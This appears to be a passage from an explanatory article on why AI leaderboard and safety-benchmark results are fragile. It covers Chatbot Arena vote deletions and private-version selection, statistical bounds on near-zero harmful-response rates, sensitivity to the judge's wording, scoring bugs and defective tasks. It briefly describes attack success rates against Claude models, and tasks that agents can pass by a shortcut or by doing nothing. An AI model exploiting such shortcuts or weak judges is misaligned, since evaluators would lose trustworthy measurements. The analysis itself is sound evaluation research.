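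Rankings based on human votes were no more fragile overall than those based on a language model's judgments. On Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took fewer deletions when humans judged, but changing the top three took fewer when the language model judged. On MT-bench, rankings based on the language model's judgments were more fragile at every level tested.

Percentages make rankings from large datasets look more fragile. By percentage, the tennis ranking seems much sturdier than Search Arena's, but removing six matches was enough to reverse it, compared with 61 votes on Search Arena. In slides for *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from earlier research that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data can change it. Six of the nine datasets fail this test. Like Oh's threshold, the rule is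 too strict for large datasets, where even a statistically significant lead can fail it, but a lead that can be reversed by removing two votes is best treated as a tie.

Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Deleting 29 votes still added another model to the group in first place. Random deletions had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 1% of the votes, Chatbot Arena's human-judged leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders of the other eight datasets never changed.

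### Choosing among private versions

Deleting a few votes may not reveal that the sample of votes is biased. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the votes on each AI model are an unbiased sample of how people judge it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Chatbot Arena's testing policy broke this assumption. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

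The policy let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and publish a score only for the one they released. Using data collected between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

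Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If the luck in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. This bias arises even if every vote is honest, because the developer's choice favours a version whose votes happened to lean its way. That one choice affects thousands of votes, so deleting the two or three most influential ones would hardly reduce the bias.

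The size of this effect is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that this figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. The gain is indeed proportional to that variation, but even LMArena's own estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes would be enough to reorder closely matched models.

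The two sides also disagree about what counts as bias. If the versions differ in quality, the one with the highest score will tend to be better as well as luckier. LMArena sees this as a benefit of testing. Singh and colleagues object that only some developers knew they could test many versions, so a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one. LMArena says the policy had been public since March 2024 and every developer could use it.

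To test the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is a fair explanation of why the scores differed, but a developer who can keep the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from that noise. In its first public response, Chatbot Arena had stressed that it published only the score of the released model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this ignored the main problem, which was that developers could choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

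New votes gradually correct the error, because the developer didn't use them to select the model. If a model's score was 20 points too high after 3,000 private votes, another 3,000 votes would reduce the expected error to about 10 points, and 27,000 more would reduce it to about 2. Discarding the private votes would remove the expected error immediately. In September 2025 the site began marking such scores as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allow developers to test several private versions.

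Arena has since found other biases that many votes share. In March 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons tended to favour the model on the left, and also any model from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. The preference for the left should roughly cancel out across models if the site assigns positions at random, but the preference for the same company helps companies whose models people already use most. Arena corrected for both by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the fit estimates the biases along with the models' scores. This works only for biases that the operators have noticed and can link to particular votes.

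## Safety scores near zero

Many safety benchmarks report a harmful-response rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge finds the model's response harmful. If a model refuses nearly everything it should, this rate is close to zero. A few more responses judged harmful can then double the rate, and a single grading fault can cause more harmless responses to be marked harmful than there are harmful ones.

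### Ten harmful responses against twenty

Suppose models P and Q each answer 500 harmful requests. P gives 10 harmful responses (2%) and Q gives 20 (4%), so P's developer can announce that P is half as likely as Q to cause harm. Twenty-five of the requests are different wordings of the same request, and P refused them all. An update then weakens P's refusals on that request, and P complies with 12 of the 25 wordings. P now has 22 harmful responses (4.4%) and ranks behind Q.

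Reversing P's lead takes 11 regraded results, compared with six for the lead of 80% over 79% in the earlier example, so P's lead was not unusually fragile in terms of item count. But the 12 failures more than doubled P's failure rate, whereas 12 extra passes would raise a capability score only from 80% to 82.4%. A claim such as "half as likely" is therefore much easier to overturn than a claim about percentage points.

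Sampling error follows the same pattern. If the prompts are independent, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points for P's original rate and 1.8 for a capability score of 80%. Relative to the score, the error is 31% for P but only 2% for the capability score. For small rates, this relative error is roughly 1/√h, where h is the number of harmful responses, so ten harmful responses give about the same relative error whether the benchmark has 500 prompts or 5,000.

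AdvBench, an older and widely used set of 520 harmful requests, contains many groups of requests with the same meaning. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) removed these duplicates and found only 58 distinct behaviours, about one for every nine prompts.

### What a clean result rules out

A model that gives no harmful responses at all may still have a harm rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

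upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the "rule of three", that puts the bound at about 3/n for n patients. It also advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

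One harmful response would raise the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. Clustering can raise it much more. If the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, and each family behaves as a single prompt, the bound is 5.6%. For AdvBench's 58 behaviours, it would be 5.0%.

Most families probably fall between these extremes. A beta-binomial model can handle them by giving each family its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.3, this model gives a bound of about 1.3% for 52 families of ten. Dividing 520 by the design effect and putting the result in the formula above would give 2.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends the beta-binomial model because the design effect corrects a variance and is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing zero failures.

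When a model fails none of the prompts, its results can't be used to estimate how strongly failures cluster. Every score is zero, so nothing varies within or between families, and the ordinary and clustered standard errors are both zero. The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from models that failed some of the prompts, and that correlation may be different for the model that passed.

Developers have begun to acknowledge the limits of such results. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". If a model has no failures in 50 independent cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%, and the bound falls to 0.06% with 5,000 cases.

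Published results don't always include the numbers readers need to calculate a bound. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. That result, in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, was four harmful results on 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers could therefore estimate the share of prompts that led to harm but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

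### How far a result should shift the odds

An upper bound doesn't tell a regulator how much more confident to be in a model after a clean test. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk" the model gives harmful responses at some rate p, and under "acceptable risk" it does so at half that rate. The test result changes the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For no harm in n independent prompts,

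likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

One harmful response in n prompts has a likelihood ratio of 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n−1). The factor of 2 is there because each prompt is twice as likely to produce harm under elevated risk. Kaur reports the evidence in bits, and the table converts the figures for 520 prompts into changes in the odds.

| Harm rate under "elevated risk" | Odds of elevated risk after no harm | Odds after one harmful response |
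|---|---|---|
| 1% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.9 |

The rarer the harm, the less a clean result means, because even an unsafe model would probably pass. A clean result and one harmful response shift the odds by equal factors at what Kaur calls the crossing rate. For these hypotheses, that rate is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below it, one harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean result, and above it the reverse is true.

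The second half of that finding offers limited reassurance. An elevated-risk model with a harmful response rate of 1% should produce about five harmful responses in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence of safety. Kaur notes that a single harmful response switches from evidence of risk to evidence of safety when the elevated-risk model's rate reaches twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27%. A run with no harmful responses therefore outweighs one harmful response as opposing evidence only when that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Clustering raises this range. If the prompts amount to 52 independent observations, the crossing rate is about 1.3%, and the equivalent of one harmful response is the failure of a whole family of prompts.

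A single confirmed harmful response can also show that the model is able to produce that output, a possibility that no number of clean results can rule out.

For very rare harms, larger benchmarks soon become impractical. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of elevated risk if the rate in question is below about 0.0014%. Kaur suggests using tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a team of testers would find a harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because testers would need reference models already known to be safe or unsafe. The team's whole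 campaign also counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred requests, because each request depends on the responses to earlier ones.

### Eight suites and their assumed harm rates

Kaur applied similar calculations to eight evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest. It is 19% with HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, and 23% with AdvBench. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

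It is easier to show that a single model's harm rate is below a given limit. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses to 299 independent prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. For a rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has.

The number of prompts is the only figure in this audit that is specific to each suite. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all of them and called these rates "defensible rather than authoritative". Two of the suites don't measure harmful responses. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The exact rates have little effect on the broad conclusion that current suites are large enough for harms that occur once in 100 prompts but not for those that occur once in 10,000.

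AdvBench's result depends on its prompts being independent. With 520 independent prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would get a clean result only 0.5% of the time. If AdvBench's 58 behaviours each acted as a single prompt, that would rise to 56%, and AdvBench would fail the 5% standard. This is the worst case, but it shows that the more encouraging half of the audit is also more exposed to clustering.

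The prompts may also differ from what people send to a deployed model. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the benchmarks resemble requests from people trying to cause harm.

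### The judge's errors set a floor

All of these bounds assume that the judge is right. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its errors affect a measured rate:

expected measured rate = d × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate)

Here d is the share of harmful responses that the judge detects, and f is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. When the true rate is close to zero, nearly all responses are safe, so the second term can be larger than the first. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge detects 90% of harmful responses but also flags 2% of safe ones. The measured rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged responses are safe. A model that gave no harmful responses would still score 2%.

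Missed harm has the opposite effect. If a judge never flags a safe response but detects only half of the harmful ones, and it flags none of the responses to 520 independent prompts, the upper bound on the harmful response rate is about 1.15%, twice the usual figure. Adding prompts does not remove either bias, as with the parser fault described earlier.

### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

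Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the wording of a judge's instructions matters. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered the same 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded those same answers under 12 different sets of instructions, all using the same definition of harm, which gave 28,812 judgments.

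Half of the instructions told the judge to break each response into separate claims, and half told it to assess the response as a whole. Within each half, some also gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
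| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3's rate moved by 24.2 percentage points, mostly because of small changes in wording rather than the two planned differences. The rate was 13.3% when the instructions called the judge "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when another version of the same combination called it "a seasoned content safety specialist".

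MiniMax M2's results are the most relevant to scores of zero. The judge rated none of its responses harmful under one set of instructions and 4.2% harmful under two others. Zhang excluded judgments that the software couldn't read, which left roughly 380 responses per model for each set. Zero harmful responses to 380 independent prompts would give an upper bound of 0.8%, but that bound accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Wording the same definition differently in the judge's instructions produced a rate five times as high as the bound.

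The study had no human grades for comparison, so it can't show which instructions were best. It also used only one main judge and one response per request.

Most of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up 100 of the 400 requests. Depending on the instructions, the harmful-response rate across the models varied by 39.6 points for copyright and by 5.4 points or less for each of the other categories. Harassment, with only 25 requests and no responses judged harmful, didn't vary at all. Copyright could therefore move the overall score by about 9.9 points, while the other six categories together could move it by at most 2.7.

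This also limits how far the study's results apply to HarmBench as its creators designed it. Mazeika and colleagues grade copyright requests with software that checks whether the response contains passages that closely match the protected text. They chose this over a language model because it is hard to tell an imitation from an attempt to reproduce the original. An evaluator who follows their procedure would avoid the largest effect Zhang found, but not the smaller ones.

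### Two readings of a rank agreement of 0.89

Despite these large shifts, the models' order changed little. Zhang compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. The average was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so the rankings under two sets of instructions differed on fewer than one pair on average.

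The models' order stayed the same because the instructions tended to move their rates in the same direction. The third version in each group was stricter for nearly every model. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 sets, so a reader who only wanted to avoid the least safe of the six models could have used any set.

The results are much less reliable for readers who need a rate. A company that accepted only models with a rate below 5% would approve Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one set of instructions and reject it under the other 11. Rankings of models with similar rates were also unreliable. Sonnet had a lower rate than GLM-5 under nine sets, a higher rate under two, and the same rate, to one decimal place, under one.

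Zhang reports that this pair reversed in 83.6% of bootstrap samples (random redraws of the 400 requests). That figure overstates the chance that new instructions will change the order, because a sample counted as a reversal whenever any two of the 12 sets ordered the pair differently. The average τ also somewhat overstates how stable the benchmark's rankings are, because the six models had widely different rates. The same judge would probably rank closely matched models less consistently. When Zhang divided the instructions among three different judge models, the average τ fell to 0.74, although that design can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording.

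A τ of 0.89 supports broad statements about which models are safer, but it gives little support for a published rate of 2% or for ranking two models whose rates differ by one or two percentage points.

### A judge that errs more on one model

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful responses half the time and the judge grades 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each model, so equal accuracy isn't enough to make the rates comparable. When true rates are near zero, a small difference in false alarms can create a large relative difference in measured rates. If two models have a true rate of 2% and the judge detects 90% of harmful responses, but wrongly flags 1% of one model's safe responses and 3% of the other's, the measured rates are 2.8% and 4.7%.

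Published results suggest that judges can make many more errors on one model than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, an error they rarely made with other models. The same study tested an attack on two other Claude models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, reversing the order. If both judges were meant to measure the same thing, at least one was badly wrong about Haiku.

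Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared judges with human graders, who labelled 6,642 of the responses collected from four models under five attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of request, and the same attack could be easier to judge on one model than on another. In one comparison, the attack that appeared most successful became the least successful after the researchers allowed for false alarms.

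The "coin flip" of the title applies to difficult cases. To save effort, the researchers collected human labels only for responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated 5,205 of those 6,642 as harmless. This left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge would grade correctly, so accuracy on a typical benchmark should be higher. Unflagged responses weren't labelled, so the study also couldn't measure how much harm the flagging judge had missed. But flagged responses make up a harmful-response rate, and we can learn little about a model from a low rate that consists mostly of false alarms.

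Schwinn and colleagues also found that judges often make the same errors, which limits the value of adding more judges. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on such responses. *HarmBench* contains similar evidence. Its main classifier disagreed with human graders on 41 of 600 responses, and a second classifier, built on a different model, made 26 of the same errors. If their errors had been independent, the two classifiers would have shared fewer than five. They were trained on some of the same data, which may explain part of the overlap.

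### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, with the same definition of harm, the same kinds of request and the same rule for combining repeated attempts. Second, the test must measure those quantities accurately. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates for each model and each attack, and correcting the scores where the error rates differ.

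A test can fail the second condition before any model has answered it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten in each of 16 categories based on companies' usage policies. They judged that only one of the ten prompts on political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If all ten prompts in a category were as harmless as that one, and the judge counted every helpful answer as harmful, a model that answered all ten helpfully would have a harmful-response rate of at least 6.25% (10 of 160).

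## Scoring bugs that reordered leaderboards

Capability benchmarks also depend on graders, and bugs in scoring software have led to wrong published scores on several of them. In the best-documented cases, someone later regraded the results, so we can compare the number of bugs with the number of items they affected.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available language models. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, had 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Models saw five worked examples and had to end their answers with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A parser then extracted the answer, converted it into a symbolic expression and compared it with the answer key.

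The Open LLM Leaderboard's math grader had faults in finding, converting and comparing answers, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). It often found no answer unless the model introduced it with the expected sentence. It couldn't convert some intervals, matrices and percentages, and it treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3 and "k = 1" as different from 1. In February 2025 Hugging Face changed three lines of code to switch to a new parser, Math-Verify, and regraded all 3,751 models ever submitted.

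The models gained 61 correct answers on average, or 4.66 percentage points, but the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled and those of Qwen models more than doubled. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking, and models derived from Qwen filled most of the places just below.

Some models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard, but the top four didn't change. The leaderboard used six tests, so if they counted equally, a 30-point gain on MATH-Hard raised a model's overall score by only five points. This small effect probably helped the leaders keep their places. In the middle of the table, which had thousands of models, a much smaller gain could move a model past 200 others.

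Hugging Face found the problem because Qwen models scored far below the results their developers had reported. Users had also complained. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the leaderboard as archived.

### Why a format fault changes ranks

Format faults affect models unequally because developers train their models to present answers differently. DeepSeek's models usually put the final answer in a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command, which the old parser couldn't read. Many other models are fine-tuned from an existing model and can inherit its answer format. One fault can therefore lower the scores of a whole family of models on many items.

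*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) isolates this effect by applying different scoring rules to the same stored responses. Two Qwen3 models each answered 500 problems eight times. They were prompted to finish with a line starting "Answer:", but had been trained to box the answer.

| Scoring rule | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only "Answer:" lines and compares text | 18.6% | 35.1% |
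| Also reads boxed answers and compares text | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Math-Verify, which compares mathematical meaning | 96.4% | 94.5% |

The larger model leads by 16.5 points under the first rule, while the smaller one leads under the other two. Following the requested format may matter if another program has to use the answer, but the first rule is a poor measure of mathematical ability.

Training can also change how a model formats its answers. After researchers trained the smaller model to write more concisely, its score rose from 18.6% to 85.0% under the first rule but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% under Math-Verify. Math-Verify now missed some answers that followed the requested format, and an extra check for these recovered 3.2 points, so the training probably had little effect on how often the model was right.

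### Two earlier problems on the same leaderboard

In 2023, users noticed that the LLaMA models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, were much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in the paper that introduced the models. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to three versions of the scoring software. The version by MMLU's creators compared the probabilities a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The version from Stanford's HELM project required the correct letter to be the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The leaderboard's version compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text.

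LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 63.6% to 55.8% under the first method and by 63.7% to 57.1% under the second, but lost by 48.8% to 52.7% under the third. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole change. Each method is defensible, so this is less clearly a bug than the parser's failures, but readers who saw only "MMLU" couldn't tell that the scores weren't comparable. Hugging Face adopted an updated version designed to match the original.

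Later that year the leaderboard added DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or sorting. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* describes two faults in how DROP was scored. One was in the step that standardizes numbers, so that 10 becomes 10.0. If a line break followed the model's 10, the program didn't convert it, so it didn't match the 10.0 in the answer key.

The other fault was that the software ended every response at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 became 12, and none of the five models examined got a decimal answer right. The same setting also penalised better models, which imitated the examples in the prompt by giving the answer and then starting another passage. The response continued until the first full stop in that passage, and DROP's main score, F1, falls when a response contains extra words. A correct one-word answer followed by 20 other words would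 earn about 9 points out of 100.

Most models scored below 10 on DROP, even when they did well on the leaderboard's other tests, and this mismatch led to the investigation. Cutting the saved responses at the first line break made the DROP scores agree much better with scores on the other tests, but it couldn't restore the missing decimals. Hugging Face estimated it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. It withdrew the test instead, partly because the last full update of the leaderboard had used eight years of processor time. The leaderboard's software followed the official DROP code closely, so comparing the two programs would not have revealed the problem.

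### CORE-Bench: 16 tasks from the scaffold, seven from the grading

Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, mentioned earlier, combined a new scaffold with corrected grading. The benchmark asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Its developers explain the two changes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, and their percentages imply these task counts:

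| Scaffold and grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, original grading | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code, original grading | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

With the new scaffold, the agent passed 16 more tasks. The corrected grading added seven passes and removed one task that was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The developers say they graded eight tasks as correct by hand, one more than the percentages imply, perhaps because the agent had already passed one of them.

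Some of the errors came from how the developers set the accepted range for each answer, which they calculated from three runs of each paper's code. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected tiny rounding differences. Other tasks were ambiguous. These problems were hard to see when the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks, since most attempts failed for other reasons. They became apparent when Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the Claude Code scaffold, investigated the results.

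The regrading did not change first place on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. Opus 4.5's best result with the original scaffold is in a four-way tie for sixth, but with Claude Code it ranked first even before any correction. The leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for the Claude Code entry. The runner-up passed 28 tasks, so gaining all eight disputed ones would bring it to 36, still below Opus 4.5's 42. Many lower-ranked agents are tied or one task apart, so regrading all of them could easily change their order.

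The division between 16 and seven also depends on the order of the changes, because the developers corrected the grades only for the new scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut. On the corrected 39-task version, Opus 4.5 passed 35 tasks with Claude Code and 32 with the original scaffold, a gap of three tasks instead of 16. Some of Claude Code's apparent advantage may have come from faulty tasks or grading, although the new version also has different tasks and the researchers may have used different settings.

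### Attempts that the grader skipped

CORE-Bench's developers publish its results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which also includes the airline tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a comparison between HAL's general-purpose scaffold and one built for τ-bench. The general-purpose scaffold trailed by 13 points on the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database.

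The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often signed off without triggering that ending. The grader scored 98% of the specialised scaffold's attempts but only 51% of the general-purpose scaffold's, and the software recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing attempts from the saved logs, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and its gap with the specialised scaffold disappeared. Among 27 runs of the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings reversed. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard.

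Most of the gain came from tasks that only required the agent to look something up. The benchmark counts these as passed if the agent leaves the database unchanged, so an agent could pass some of them by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The fault made the comparison unfair, but the corrected score may still overstate the agent's skill.

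Fixing a scoring bug can also change rankings or introduce new bugs. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a correct and publicly announced grading fix reversed four of 136 pairwise rankings and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another part of the regrading software identified a special test mode by checking for one agent's exact name. A closely related agent's name did not match in four files, and those files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

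### A perfect score from two answers

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. In one task, models matched each of 1,000 software vulnerabilities to a category of weakness. The parser could read only two of Gemma-4's answers, and both were correct. The scoring program divided correct answers by readable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100%, the highest of the ten models.

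Dividing by all 1,000 questions replaces Gemma-4's inflated score with 0.2%, the lowest score, which far understates its ability. Many of its responses were meaningless strings of numbers. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task with standardised prompts, settings and grading, the model scored 70.9% and ranked fifth.

Other faults made models look unable to do tasks they could do well. SecEval limited responses to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The grader searched these messages for answer letters and found enough accidental matches to report a score of 0.3%. Raising the limit to 16 increased the score to 81.4%. On the 30,000-question RedSage-Bench, the software stopped each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 scored zero because its reasoning contained a line break before the answer. Letting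 it finish raised its score to 85.9%.

The CyberMetric prompt specified the answer format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Gemma-4 answered with a literal X on 404 of the 500 questions, and another model returned nothing on 490. The researchers could diagnose such failures because they had kept the raw responses.

Standardising all eight benchmarks moved nine of the ten models at least three places on at least one of them. GPT-5.4 was the exception, but the published SecEval ranks appear to use its repaired score of 81.4% as the original. Its actual original score of 0.3% would have put it last, while its repaired score and its standardised score of 82.0% both put it first.

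Not all of these changes correct clear mistakes, since the standardised version makes some debatable grading choices of its own. It also changes several settings at once, so we can't attribute every change in rank to one fault. The largest effects are unusual. For the eight models affected by the choice of extraction rule, the median difference was 1.3 points and the maximum was 79.7.

### How many faults it took

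The counts of faults below are estimates, because one faulty program can contain several related mistakes.

| Case | Results affected | Faults | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard | about 229,000 across all models | at least three, in one parser | some models rose 200 places or more |
| DROP | more than half of the examples needed rerunning | two | penalised better models |
| CORE-Bench regrading | a net seven tasks for one agent | between two and seven | none for first place |
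| HAL airline tasks | about half of one scaffold's attempts | one | reversed 48 of 351 pairs |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | all 2,189 questions | one | last place instead of first |
| Vulnerability matching, Gemma-4 | 998 of 1,000 questions | two | first place instead of fifth |

In the HAL and SecEval cases, correcting one fault changed the order. Hugging Face didn't report how much each of the parser's faults contributed, but the Qwen3-8B test suggests that one fault can account for most of the change. Reading boxed answers accounted for 59.6 points of that model's 77.8-point rise, and comparing mathematical meaning accounted for the other 18.2. In CORE-Bench, by contrast, some errors were specific to single tasks. It may have had the most separate faults of any case in the table, although it had the fewest affected results.

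We can't estimate how common such faults are from these cases, because people investigated most of them after seeing surprisingly low scores. Developers also have more reason to complain about a low score than a high one. Smaller faults are harder to notice, but they can still reverse a ranking as close as A and B's in the worked example.

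## Contaminated and defective groups of tasks

Problems with the tasks can also make scores wrong, even when the scoring software works correctly. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, which usually raises that model's score. A task is defective if its tests reject valid solutions, which lowers scores, or accept incomplete ones, which raises them. Both problems tend to affect many tasks at once.

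### Why bad tasks come in groups

SWE-bench's tests come from the pull requests (proposed code changes) that resolved each issue. Developers wrote each pull request's tests to check one particular fix and had little reason to allow for other correct fixes or to catch every incomplete one, so the same defect can appear in dozens of tasks.

The fixes are also public, so a company that trains a model on one project's GitHub history gives it the answers to every task from that project. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. They considered it safe to assume that all current models had been trained on the code, and probably on the issues too.

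Errors in exam questions cluster by source as well. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but the figure was 57% for virology and more than 20% for logical fallacies and college chemistry. Many virology questions came from one textbook, and the researchers suspect that MMLU's creators extracted them incorrectly. In chemistry, software split questions that ran over several lines, so part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared.

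### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to release SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described it as a more reliable version of SWE-bench. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the 500 that passed made up Verified. OpenAI re-examined the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

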